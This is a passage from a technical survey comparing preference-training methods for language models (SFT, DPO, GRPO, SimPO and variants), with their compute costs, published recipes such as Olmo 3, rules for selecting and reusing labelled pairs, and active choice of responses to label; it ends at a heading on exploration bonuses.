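| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
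| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (online) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

At 0.5 billion parameters, online training brought no benefit. At 1.5 billion, GRPO scored highest, 3.6 points ahead of SFT and 8.9 ahead of DPO. Li suggests that the larger model found enough correct solutions to learn from. That is consistent with how GRPO works, because it learns nothing from a group of four wrong answers. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, all four attempts fail 41% of the time, compared with 23% if the chance is 31%. Two other versions of GRPO did much worse, so online training did not guarantee a good result.

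The study included no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether online training keeps its advantage at larger sizes.

SimPO went from last to first at 7 billion parameters, but its lead came from formatting. The scores in the table count an answer only if it follows the expected format. When answers are extracted more flexibly, DPO leads with 85.0%, and SimPO falls to fourth with 81.0%, just ahead of SFT with 80.3%. The reversal between SFT and DPO is better supported, because SFT beats DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and DPO beats SFT at 7 billion by either measure. Formatting also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7% by the strict measure and 62.9% by the flexible one.

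#### The cost of each point

Li reports that online training took 46 times as long as offline training at 0.5 billion parameters (183 minutes versus 4). The online run also used two GPUs instead of one, so it took about 90 times as many GPU-hours. The next table shows each method's GPU-hours per percentage point gained over the untrained model.

| Model size | Method | GPU-hours | Points gained | GPU-hours per point |
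|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | DPO | 0.07 | 14.4 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 6.1 | 12.9 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 billion | SFT | 0.23 | 23.2 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 0.33 | 17.9 | 0.018 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 2.8 | 26.8 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | SimPO | 5.5 | 10.0 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | DPO | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.75 |
| 7 billion | SFT | 5.5 | 0.6 | 9.2 |

The average compute per point can mislead a planner, because the last points take more compute than the first. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO takes about 2.6 more GPU-hours than SFT and scores 3.6 points higher. Those extra points take 0.7 GPU-hours each, seven times GRPO's average per point.

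The timings also don't follow model size. GRPO took 183 minutes at 0.5 billion parameters but only about 84 at 1.5 billion. DPO took 13 minutes at 3 billion and about 360 at 7 billion, although the expected increase based on the FLOP count is two to three times. Something in the software or the settings must account for much of this, so the 46-fold figure applies to one system and is not a sound basis for another team's budget.

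The choice of method mattered little outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the trained models differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 points on a test of competition mathematics and 0.47 points on average across three tests of general reasoning. These results give little reason to expect the rankings to carry over to human preferences.

#### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, running each method with five seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%. The best variant, ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term, averaged 53.9%. After correction for the 19 comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and only SimPO, which averaged 38.2%, was significantly worse.

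The variants may still differ in quality. Plain DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With only five runs each, a variant with a similar spread would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. A real improvement of 3 or 4 points could easily fail it.

A software bug adds to the uncertainty. The data shuffler ignored the seed, and 12 of the 20 variants ended with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Li later fixed the bug and repeated the main offline comparison at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds, which gave the same ranking of methods.

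SimPO's poor showing may be due to its settings. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, the preferred response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected one's by 5 to meet the margin. This means its tokens have to be about 150 times as probable on average, which training will hardly ever achieve. The variants ran with default settings, so the experiment supports starting with plain DPO but doesn't show how good a well-tuned variant could be.

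The list also includes a variant labelled online DPO, which scored 48.4%. But runs in this experiment took only 14 to 27 minutes, so this variant may not have generated new responses during training.

### What published recipes do

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, discloses more about its training than most developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training after pretraining: SFT, offline DPO and then reinforcement learning based on GRPO. The Think models, which reason at length before answering, had a pool of 200,000 preference pairs. The Instruct models, which answer directly, had 259,922 prompts for DPO.

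Ai2 made the Think pairs without buying labels. It used a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to write the chosen responses and one with 0.6 billion to write the rejected ones, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. The Instruct data combined such pairs with pairs chosen by a GPT judge.

DPO on the Think responses raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 72.9, while imitating the chosen responses alone lowered it to 64.5. None of the responses came from the policy, so we would expect a weak result from DPO under the coverage argument. A policy can evidently learn from the contrast between the two responses in a fixed pair, even if it would never write either one.

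In tests with the Instruct model, adding preference pairs improved scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chat responses, and on a set of logic puzzles, up to roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, scores stalled or fell, so Ai2 treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested the stages separately on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. The table gives averages over ten tests, from one run each.

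| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Offline DPO added more than reinforcement learning did, and using both worked best. The differences are small for single runs, but the result agrees with Ai2's finding that the DPO model was never a worse starting point for reinforcement learning than the SFT model.

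In the reinforcement learning stage, programs checked answers in mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and a language model judged chat responses. The stage therefore does not test reward models trained on preference pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 42.2% to 69.7%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8%, but raised the score on a mathematics competition from 35.2 to 67.8. A team whose target is human preference could have stopped after DPO.

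For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a DPO run used far less computing time than the first reinforcement learning run. A full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, so each setting used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days. On the 224 GPUs Ai2 used for this model, that is about 27,000 GPU-hours.

Ai2 then continued the best run for another 21 days, or 113,000 GPU-hours. This cost about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The score on a test of precise instruction-following rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and performance had not levelled off. Hou and colleagues and the ByteDance researchers had seen quality level off or decline when policies trained against learned reward models. The checking programs may explain the difference, because a policy cannot exploit them as easily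 as it can a learned reward model, but the models and tasks also differed.

Better software also reduced the GPU time needed. One pass over the reinforcement learning data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model originally took 14 days on nine eight-GPU machines, or about 24,000 GPU-hours. After Ai2 changed how the system batches responses and updates weights during generation, a pass took seven days on five machines, or about 6,700 GPU-hours. The DPO stage for the Instruct version needs far less hardware. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated it on eight GPUs.

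Mistral AI used online DPO to train Ministral 3. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one. The loss uses these probabilities instead of a hard label, so pairs that the reward model is unsure about have less effect. *Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version. For the reasoning models, Mistral AI ran online DPO last, after GRPO, to improve conversation. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score dropped after reinforcement learning, which suggests why it can be useful to run DPO afterward.

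Smaller projects often use fixed pairs. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a web research agent with offline DPO to avoid the cost of live interaction. The SFT model attempted each task several times, and its two best attempts were paired with its two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. Because these pairs came from the starting policy, their coverage was good at least at the beginning of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) also describes an offline, DPO-style stage after SFT, with no separate reward model.

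*StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a model for statistics, first tried GRPO and then moved to DPO, which gave better overall results. The comparison was not controlled, because most of the DPO runs started from newer SFT models than the GRPO runs.

### Choosing by label price, computing budget and model size

The choice depends partly on the price of labels. In the earlier example with 8 billion parameters, 20,000 human labels cost $10,000. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, a DPO run on them costs about $23, while training a reward model and running GRPO costs roughly $590 to $1,130. Online training therefore adds 6% to 11% to the total bill. The same money would buy at most about 2,200 more labels, which, by the scaling law in the previous section, would help about an eighth as much as going from 600 labels to 1,200. With free public pairs, however, online training makes the whole project 25 to 50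 times as expensive.

When labels are expensive, there is reason to spend more on computing if the reward model is good enough. Reserving some of the label budget for responses the policy generates later also helps, because the first labels cover those responses least.

The unit of computing budget in the table is one offline DPO run on the same prompts, which a planner can time on their own hardware. The table's split by model size is its least certain part because it rests mainly on Li's results in school mathematics. If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning needs no preference labels, and the choice depends only on the computing budget and model size.

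| Price of a label | Computing budget | Up to 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.05, or the pairs already exist | Under 10 DPO runs | SFT on the best responses, with offline DPO as a comparison | Offline DPO, tuning the learning rate, β and number of pairs |
| Under $0.05, or the pairs already exist | 10 to 50 DPO runs | SFT, then a short online trial | Offline DPO, then a few rounds of periodic DPO |
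| Under $0.05, or the pairs already exist | Over 50 DPO runs | Online DPO or GRPO, if the model already gives some good answers | Offline DPO, then online DPO or GRPO |
| $0.50 or more | Under 10 DPO runs | SFT, then offline DPO on pairs sampled from the resulting model | Offline DPO on pairs sampled from the starting policy |
| $0.50 or more | 10 to 50 DPO runs | Reward model and periodic DPO | Reward model and periodic DPO, with some labels kept for later responses |
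| $0.50 or more | Over 50 DPO runs | Reward model with online DPO or GRPO, if the model already gives some good answers | Offline DPO, then a reward model with online DPO or GRPO, and new labels as the policy changes |

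## Selecting and reusing pairs that already have labels

A set of labelled pairs usually contains mislabelled pairs, near-duplicates and pairs from which the policy learns little. Dropping these before training saves computing, but the developers have already paid for the labels. To spend less on labels too, they have to choose which pairs to label, which the next section covers.

Claims about small datasets therefore need three separate counts. Labels bought are all the judgements the developers paid for, including those on pairs they later dropped. Pairs trained on are what remains after selection. Distinct prompts are the different questions among those pairs. Suppose labellers rank four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, which yields six labels per prompt:

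| Use of the same rankings | Labels bought | Pairs trained on | Distinct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 60,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Best against worst only | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The clearest tenth of those | 60,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first and last rows both needed 60,000 labels, although the last looks 60 times as efficient if only the pairs used for training are counted. The labels would cost $900 from an AI judge at $0.015 each, or $30,000 from people at $0.50 each. In the earlier example with an 8-billion-parameter model, cutting 10,000 pairs to 1,000 saves about $11 of computing per DPO run. Selecting pairs after labelling is therefore worthwhile mainly if it produces a better model.

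### How the selection rules work

The most common rule is to keep the pairs with the largest reward margin, which is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Developers do this because wrong labels are most frequent among near-ties. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason. Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 point, so it should win 73% of comparisons. If labellers record the wrong choice 15% of the time, it wins only 66%, and the gap estimated from those labels shrinks to 0.67 points. Pairs with large margins contain fewer errors and tend to overstate the true gap, which offsets the shrinkage.

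A second rule is meant to remove mislabelled pairs by dropping any pair whose rejected response gets the higher score from the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes too, but the rule can still help. Suppose 85% of the labels are right, the reward model picks the better response 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then agree on 71 pairs out of 100, and 96% of the labels on those pairs are right. By the earlier formula for random errors, the original 100 pairs are worth 49 error-free pairs, while the remaining 71 are worth 60, even though 17 of the 29 dropped pairs had correct labels. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because labellers and reward models tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, where the two responses are close in quality.

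A pair can have a wide margin even when its chosen response is poor, if the rejected one is terrible. Developers can require the chosen response to score above some cutoff. They can also ask a judge to rate the prompt, because one answer to a vague question is rarely clearly better than another.

Selecting pairs by their difficulty for the current model is harder. DPO's gradient is small on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, which is a reason to train on those it ranks wrongly, but a mislabelled pair can also appear to be ranked wrongly. The problem is not visible in the training loss, because Deng and colleagues found that loss fell as quickly on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive. On Reddit summaries, however, training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative reward-model margins gave a win rate of 22%, compared with 66% for the most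 positive and 47% for random pairs.

Selecting pairs one at a time can also produce a set with little variety. For instance, bugs in code are easy to spot, so one margin threshold for all tasks might fill the set with programming questions. Developers therefore remove duplicates and set different thresholds for different kinds of task.

### A tenth of UltraFeedback

Deng and colleagues combine two margins. One comes from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For the other, they train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and use the scores it implies, log(π_θ/π_ref). The two margins are almost uncorrelated, so each can catch pairs that the other misjudges. The method converts each margin m to a probability that the label is right, using a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and combines the two:

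$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}, \qquad p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Here clip replaces any margin outside the limits L and U with the nearer limit. With L = −2 and U = 8, margins of 6 and 0 become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which combine to 0.5. Two margins of 4 become probabilities of 0.6 each, which combine to 0.69. A pair that both sources moderately favour therefore ranks above a pair that only one source strongly favours.

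The main experiment used 6,000 pairs selected from UltraFeedback and 6,000 from a second dataset, each of which has about 60,000 pairs. The second dataset uses similar prompts, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the pair. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions, for an instruct model and a base model after basic fine-tuning.

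| Pairs used for DPO | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Llama responses, base | Llama responses, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 22.6% | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| 6,000 at random | 11.0% | 24.6% | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| 6,000 with similar responses | 11.4% | 28.0% | 7.9% | 34.3% |
| 6,000 by reward-model margin | 14.8% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 34.8% |
| 6,000 by implied margin | 17.8% | 29.4% | 16.3% | 32.9% |
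| 6,000 by both margins | 19.1% | 30.5% | 20.0% | 36.5% |
| All | 15.3% | 26.5% | 16.5% | 32.4% |

Training on the pairs selected by the combined rule gave win rates about 4 points higher than training on the full dataset in every column. After a correction for response length, the advantage was 1.4 to 2.2 points in three columns and 4.1 in the last. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the corrected advantage was only 0.2 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points from the choice of questions, so the fact that the differences all favor the combined rule is better evidence than any single difference.

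Better pairs may not explain all of the improvement. Every run made two passes with the same learning rate, so training on the full dataset took ten times as many updates as training on the subset. In a smaller experiment on Reddit summaries, training on 2,000 random pairs gave a win rate of 46.5%, while training on all 92,858 gave 36.8%. A random subset has about the same share of bad labels as the whole, so the gap of about 10 points must come from chance or from training too long for the settings. A full-data run with its own learning rate and stopping point would be a fairer baseline.

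Scoring the pool offsets part of the computing saved by training on fewer pairs. Two passes over UltraFeedback took about 9 hours on four A100s, or 36 GPU-hours, while training on the 6,000 selected pairs would take about 3.5 GPU-hours. But Deng and colleagues also report that scoring 100,000 responses took 8 GPU-hours. At that rate, scoring both responses in all 61,135 pairs would take about 10 GPU-hours, and running the small model over them before and after its DPO training would take about 7 more. The total is roughly 21 GPU-hours, which saves only about 40% even though the selection uses about 10% of the pairs. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, the saving is about $60. Developers need to score the pool only once, though, so ten runs would take about 53 GPU-hours in total instead of 360.

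Selecting pairs saves less computing when the policy being trained writes the responses. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of periodic DPO with 20,000 prompts and five responses per prompt in each round, and trained on 5,000 of the pairs. The instruct model's final win rate was 55.0%, compared with 53.1% when it trained on all the pairs. Generation and scoring still took 14 GPU-hours per round, so training on a quarter of the pairs cut the total by about a quarter, from 26 GPU-hours to roughly 19.

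### UltraMix

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied several rules together to select a dataset, UltraMix, from five public ones. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs for training, 30% fewer than the 272,898 in TuluDPO, the best of the five. But the five datasets together contain about 443,000 labelled pairs before duplicates are removed, so UltraMix draws on about 60% more labels than TuluDPO.

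A 70-billion-parameter judge rated every prompt for quality and difficulty, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored both responses. The researchers kept pairs whose prompts were rated good or excellent, excluding very easy prompts. The chosen response also had to score higher than the rejected one and above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or the 80th for the code dataset. After the researchers removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs remained.

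Models trained on this first selection did worse on coding and following instructions than those trained on TuluDPO. The researchers then added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, followed by 3,000 reasoning and information-seeking pairs with high-scoring responses but only average prompts. The table gives averages over 14 tests.

| Pairs used for DPO | Number | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
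| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| First selection | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used results on the same tests to decide which pairs to add. Results on the six additional models show that the recipe transfers to other models, but not that it would do as well on other tests.

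The filters worked much better together than alone. Dropping TuluDPO pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one raised Llama's average from 54.0 to 54.9. But a version of UltraMix that used only this filter scored just 51.7, and a version with only the prompt-quality filter scored 53.3. A filter that helps on one dataset may therefore not help on a mixture, where it also changes the balance of tasks.

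Djuhera and colleagues also found that selecting pairs with wide margins can lower scores. On HelpSteer3, a newer set of human preferences, keeping only the pairs with the largest margins lowered the average score by about a point for Llama and slightly less for Qwen. Checking only which response scored higher raised both averages by roughly half a point. Their comparison of margin filtering with UltraMix is less reliable. The scores for filtering by margin and prompt quality match the first selection's to two decimals on all 14 tests for both models. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

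The computing saved per run is small. Djuhera and colleagues report that DPO with the Llama model took 11 GPU-hours on TuluDPO and 8 on UltraMix. These are probably hours for the whole eight-GPU machine, because 11 hours on a single A100 would require an implausible utilisation of over 80%. The saving would then be about 24 GPU-hours, or $98.

Scoring the pool took more computing than one training run on UltraMix saves. Running the reward model on 443,000 pairs takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs if the pairs are as long as those in TuluDPO. The judge would need another 6.2 × 10¹⁸ even if it processed only 100 tokens per prompt. Each run on UltraMix saves about 4 × 10¹⁸, counting the reference model, so a team that did its own scoring would have to train at least three models this way to break even. The annotations are public, so other teams can use them without repeating the scoring.

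### Building pairs from several responses

When developers have several scored responses to a prompt, they usually pair the highest-scored with the lowest-scored, because a wide gap makes a wrong label less likely. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a reward model's score is true quality plus independent error with half the variance of true quality. With two responses per prompt, the model puts about 20% of pairs in the wrong order. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of five reduces this to about 3.5%. Generating and scoring five responses instead of two raises the computing per trained pair from 24NT to 36NT, including the DPO update.

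The calculation assumes random errors, but a reward model's biases show most in extreme scores. If it scores longer responses higher, the best and worst of five may just be the longest and the shortest. Deng and colleagues found that many pairs with the widest gap under one reward model were ambiguous under another of similar accuracy. One alternative is to prefer pairs with high absolute scores and a moderate gap, as in AIR, a method for building new datasets that Djuhera and colleagues describe.

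Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how large the gap in quality between the two responses has to be. They built 21 datasets from seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset matched one model's responses with those of a smaller model. GPT-4o rated a sample of the responses from 1 to 5. The policy's quality after DPO rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets, which paired the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, left the policy worse than before. During training the policy became less likely to produce either response in a pair, which may do harm when even the rejected response is better than what the policy writes.

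This result is compatible with the success of margin selection on UltraFeedback. Choosing pairs with wide margins within a noisy dataset also removes wrong labels, while Geng and colleagues changed the average gap between whole datasets. Once most pairs are ranked correctly, a wider gap seems to add little.

### Learning from two weak responses

The same study also examined whether the chosen response has to be good. Its hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than those it already generates. The Olmo 3 pairs described in the previous section are based on the same idea.

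Training on preference pairs can push a model far beyond the examples in them. Geng and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. When they instead used DPO to make the model prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and comparing answers with three headings each left it at 6.1. The model learned the direction of the difference within the pairs, which is useful if that difference is better reasoning but harmful if it is a habit of style.

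The large-scale experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. For each prompt, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen response, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected response. The researchers assumed the larger model's response was better, so nobody judged the responses.

| Preference data | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
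| Original Tülu 3 pairs, from strong models with GPT-4o labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 billion over 1 billion | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 59.3 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data while saving about $10,000 in GPT-4o labels and about 94% of the computing for generating responses. When GPT-4o relabelled these pairs, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of them, and the new labels gave an average of 62.9, which was no improvement. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the policy, helped less than their gap would predict (last row), which suggests a lower limit on quality.

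Geng and colleagues prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, where a student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to those of a worse teacher. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how well the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match. Learning succeeds, given enough dimensions and a suitable training length, if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e > 0$$

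The first term is the difference between the teachers times the student's room for improvement. In the second, e measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's errors. If α₀ = 0.6, α_c = 0.3 and α_r = 0.1, which correspond to 70%, 60% and 53% correct answers, the first term is 0.128 and the student improves if e is below 0.21. Unrelated errors in 1,000 dimensions would typically give e a magnitude of about 0.035. If both teachers come from the same model family as the student, their errors may be related, which would make the condition harder to meet.

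### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

Developers can also reuse responses across pairs, for example by pairing the best response to a prompt with each of four worse ones. This gives four pairs without new prompts, though the pairs share a chosen response and much of their information.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tried this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the task of continuing Shakespeare's sonnets. The chosen response was always the original text, and the rejected ones were the model's own attempts. They measured quality with chrF, which counts matching character sequences.

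| Pairs | Distinct prompts | Best chrF | Gain over the model before DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 0 |

Training on 325 pairs gave worse results than training on 97, but those two runs also started from different models. The runs with 65 and 325 pairs can be compared more fairly because they used the same prompts and starting model. In the 325-pair run, which had five rejected responses per prompt, no epoch improved on the starting model.

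This evidence is weak because the test had only 12 poems, and repeating the sampling with different seeds changed chrF by about 0.28, as much as the largest gain. Feng and Yang also report the best epoch of each run, which favours lucky results. The larger set had five times as many updates per epoch at the same learning rate, so training on it may have been too fast. Still, the result agrees with Hou and colleagues, who found that reward models learn more from the same number of solutions when these cover more questions. A planner with a budget of 10,000 pairs should probably prefer 10,000 prompts with one pair each to 2,000 prompts with five pairs each, unless new prompts are scarce.

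### A second pass over the same pairs

Training for another epoch reuses every label with no further labeling cost. For an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a second epoch takes about 18 GPU-hours, or $74. The same number of new labels would cost about $900 from an AI judge and $30,600 from people. A second epoch is worth trying even if it improves the model only slightly, provided the developers save the model at the end of the first.

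The benefit of training on the same pairs for several epochs varies with the method and the task. Gao and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained a reward model for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons. Feng and Yang ran DPO on a classification task with 283,011 examples. The best result came after five epochs but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. In their sonnet runs, the best epoch was the second with 97 pairs and the fourth with 65. These are single runs of a very small model, and a planner can't use them to choose a number of epochs.

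The clearest damage occurred when Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for two epochs on 6,000 selected pairs with a small β of 0.01. Both models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. Either stopping after the first epoch or lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ avoided the problem. The section on unstable training explains why such runs break down.

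β determines how long a pair keeps influencing the policy. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio of the chosen response 50 points above that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the pair's effect on the weights has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength, so a second pass changes little. With β = 0.01, it is still at about 76%. A small β also makes it possible to get more out of a few pairs. At β = 0.01, 3,000 selected pairs with responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave that model about the same quality as the full set of nearly 60,000. A small β, repeated passes and a high learning rate all make the policy move further on the same labels, so developers who change one should recheck the others.

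### Training on selected tokens

Selection can also happen inside a response. If two answers about garlic differ only in one claim, most of their tokens say nothing about the preference. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, gives every token a score. For a token in the chosen response, this is

$$s = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta$$

and for the rejected response the sign is reversed. A high score means that the reference model finds a good token more likely than the policy does, or a bad token less likely. The DPO loss then uses only the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The reference model cannot be a copy of the starting policy, because every score would be zero at the first step. It has to be a better-trained model. Another method, SePO, uses token-level rewards from a separate model instead.

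The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. All runs used 80,000 labelled pairs, so the method did not reduce the number of labels.

| Method | 0.5-billion policy | 3-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| Selected tokens, reference model of the same size | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Distillation from a larger model | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Selected tokens, larger reference model | 22.5% | 26.9% |

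With a reference model of the same size, the gain of 1.1 to 1.3 points is within the error expected from 500 queries. The large gains appear only with reference models of 10 and 33 billion parameters. Distillation, which trains the policy to follow a larger model, achieves most of this improvement without selecting tokens. Selection may still help, since the smaller policy with the larger reference model did better when keeping 40% of tokens than when keeping 80% (22.5% against 19.3%).

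Ignoring 60% of the tokens in the loss saves very little computing, although Dong also presents the method as a way to reduce it. Both models still have to process every token to calculate the scores, and the backward pass has to go through the earlier tokens that the selected ones depend on. The larger reference model adds far more computing than this could save. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, replacing a reference model of the same size with one of 10 billion parameters raises the computing per token almost sixfold, unless the developers store its scores and reuse them in later epochs.

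## Choosing which responses to send for labelling

Developers usually generate more responses than they intend to label and choose which to compare, so that they can buy fewer labels. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, eight responses of 1,000 tokens cost about one cent to generate, at 5% utilisation and $4.10 per GPU-hour. That is about 2% of the price of a $0.50 human label, but more than half the price of a $0.015 label from an AI judge.

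### Why some comparisons carry more information

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so measuring the gap with the same precision takes about five times as many labels in the second case.

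Labelling a tied pair can also be useless. If two answers about garlic are paraphrases of each other, people will pick each one half the time, so the label is random. A single reward model outputs 50% for such a pair, but it may also output 50% for responses unlike anything in its training data, where a label would help a lot.

An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on the same labels from different starting weights, can distinguish the two cases. Suppose all the models predict 50% for the paraphrases, while for another pair half predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A label on the second pair would show which models are wrong.

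*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Out of 16 responses, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Rules that use one model's uncertainty

Ensembles take extra work to build, so several simpler rules use only the policy itself. *CoAct* (2026) describes three that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. The first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers vary most, measured by the entropy

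$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big)$$

where the M responses come from the policy. Since the formula uses the probability of the whole response, it favours prompts with long answers unless the developers correct for length. The second rule picks pairs for which the policy's implied scores are closest. The third combines them, first choosing prompts by entropy and then choosing pairs among the responses.

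Researchers disagree about whether to label pairs of responses that are close in quality. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative and proves a bound on the number of labels needed by a method that selects them. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and report results at least as good as those of fixed selection rules, using as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

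The two positions concern different uses of the label. A reward model needs labels for pairs whose order is in doubt. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so the chosen response should be clearly better, as in the experiments of Deng and colleagues and Geng and colleagues. But if a reward model can already predict the winner reliably, developers may not need to buy that label.

### Looking for responses that the policy rarely gives

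All these rules choose among responses that the policy has produced, so none can select the best kind of answer if the policy never produces it. Ordinary online DPO relies on chance to produce such answers, which *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration.

They prove that chance can be extremely slow when the KL penalty is weak. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference model almost never gives the better one. For some such reference model, and with a probability that does not shrink as β falls, online DPO stays at least 1/8 of a point below the best achievable objective for the first

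$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of labelling. This is about 134,000 rounds for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005. The same argument covers periodic and offline DPO.

A weak penalty makes the problem worse because it makes rare responses worth finding. Suppose a careful answer about garlic scores 1 point more than the usual one, and the reference model gives it once in 22,000 responses. With β = 0.5, the best policy would give it only 0.03% of the time, so missing it matters little. With β = 0.05, the best policy would give it more than 99.99% of the time, but a passive run has to generate about 22,000 responses to produce one.

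The result describes a worst case because it treats the two responses as unrelated. But a language model that learns to be slightly more careful on one question will usually become more careful on others, so good answers may become common gradually, without a lucky first discovery.

#### Exploration bonuses

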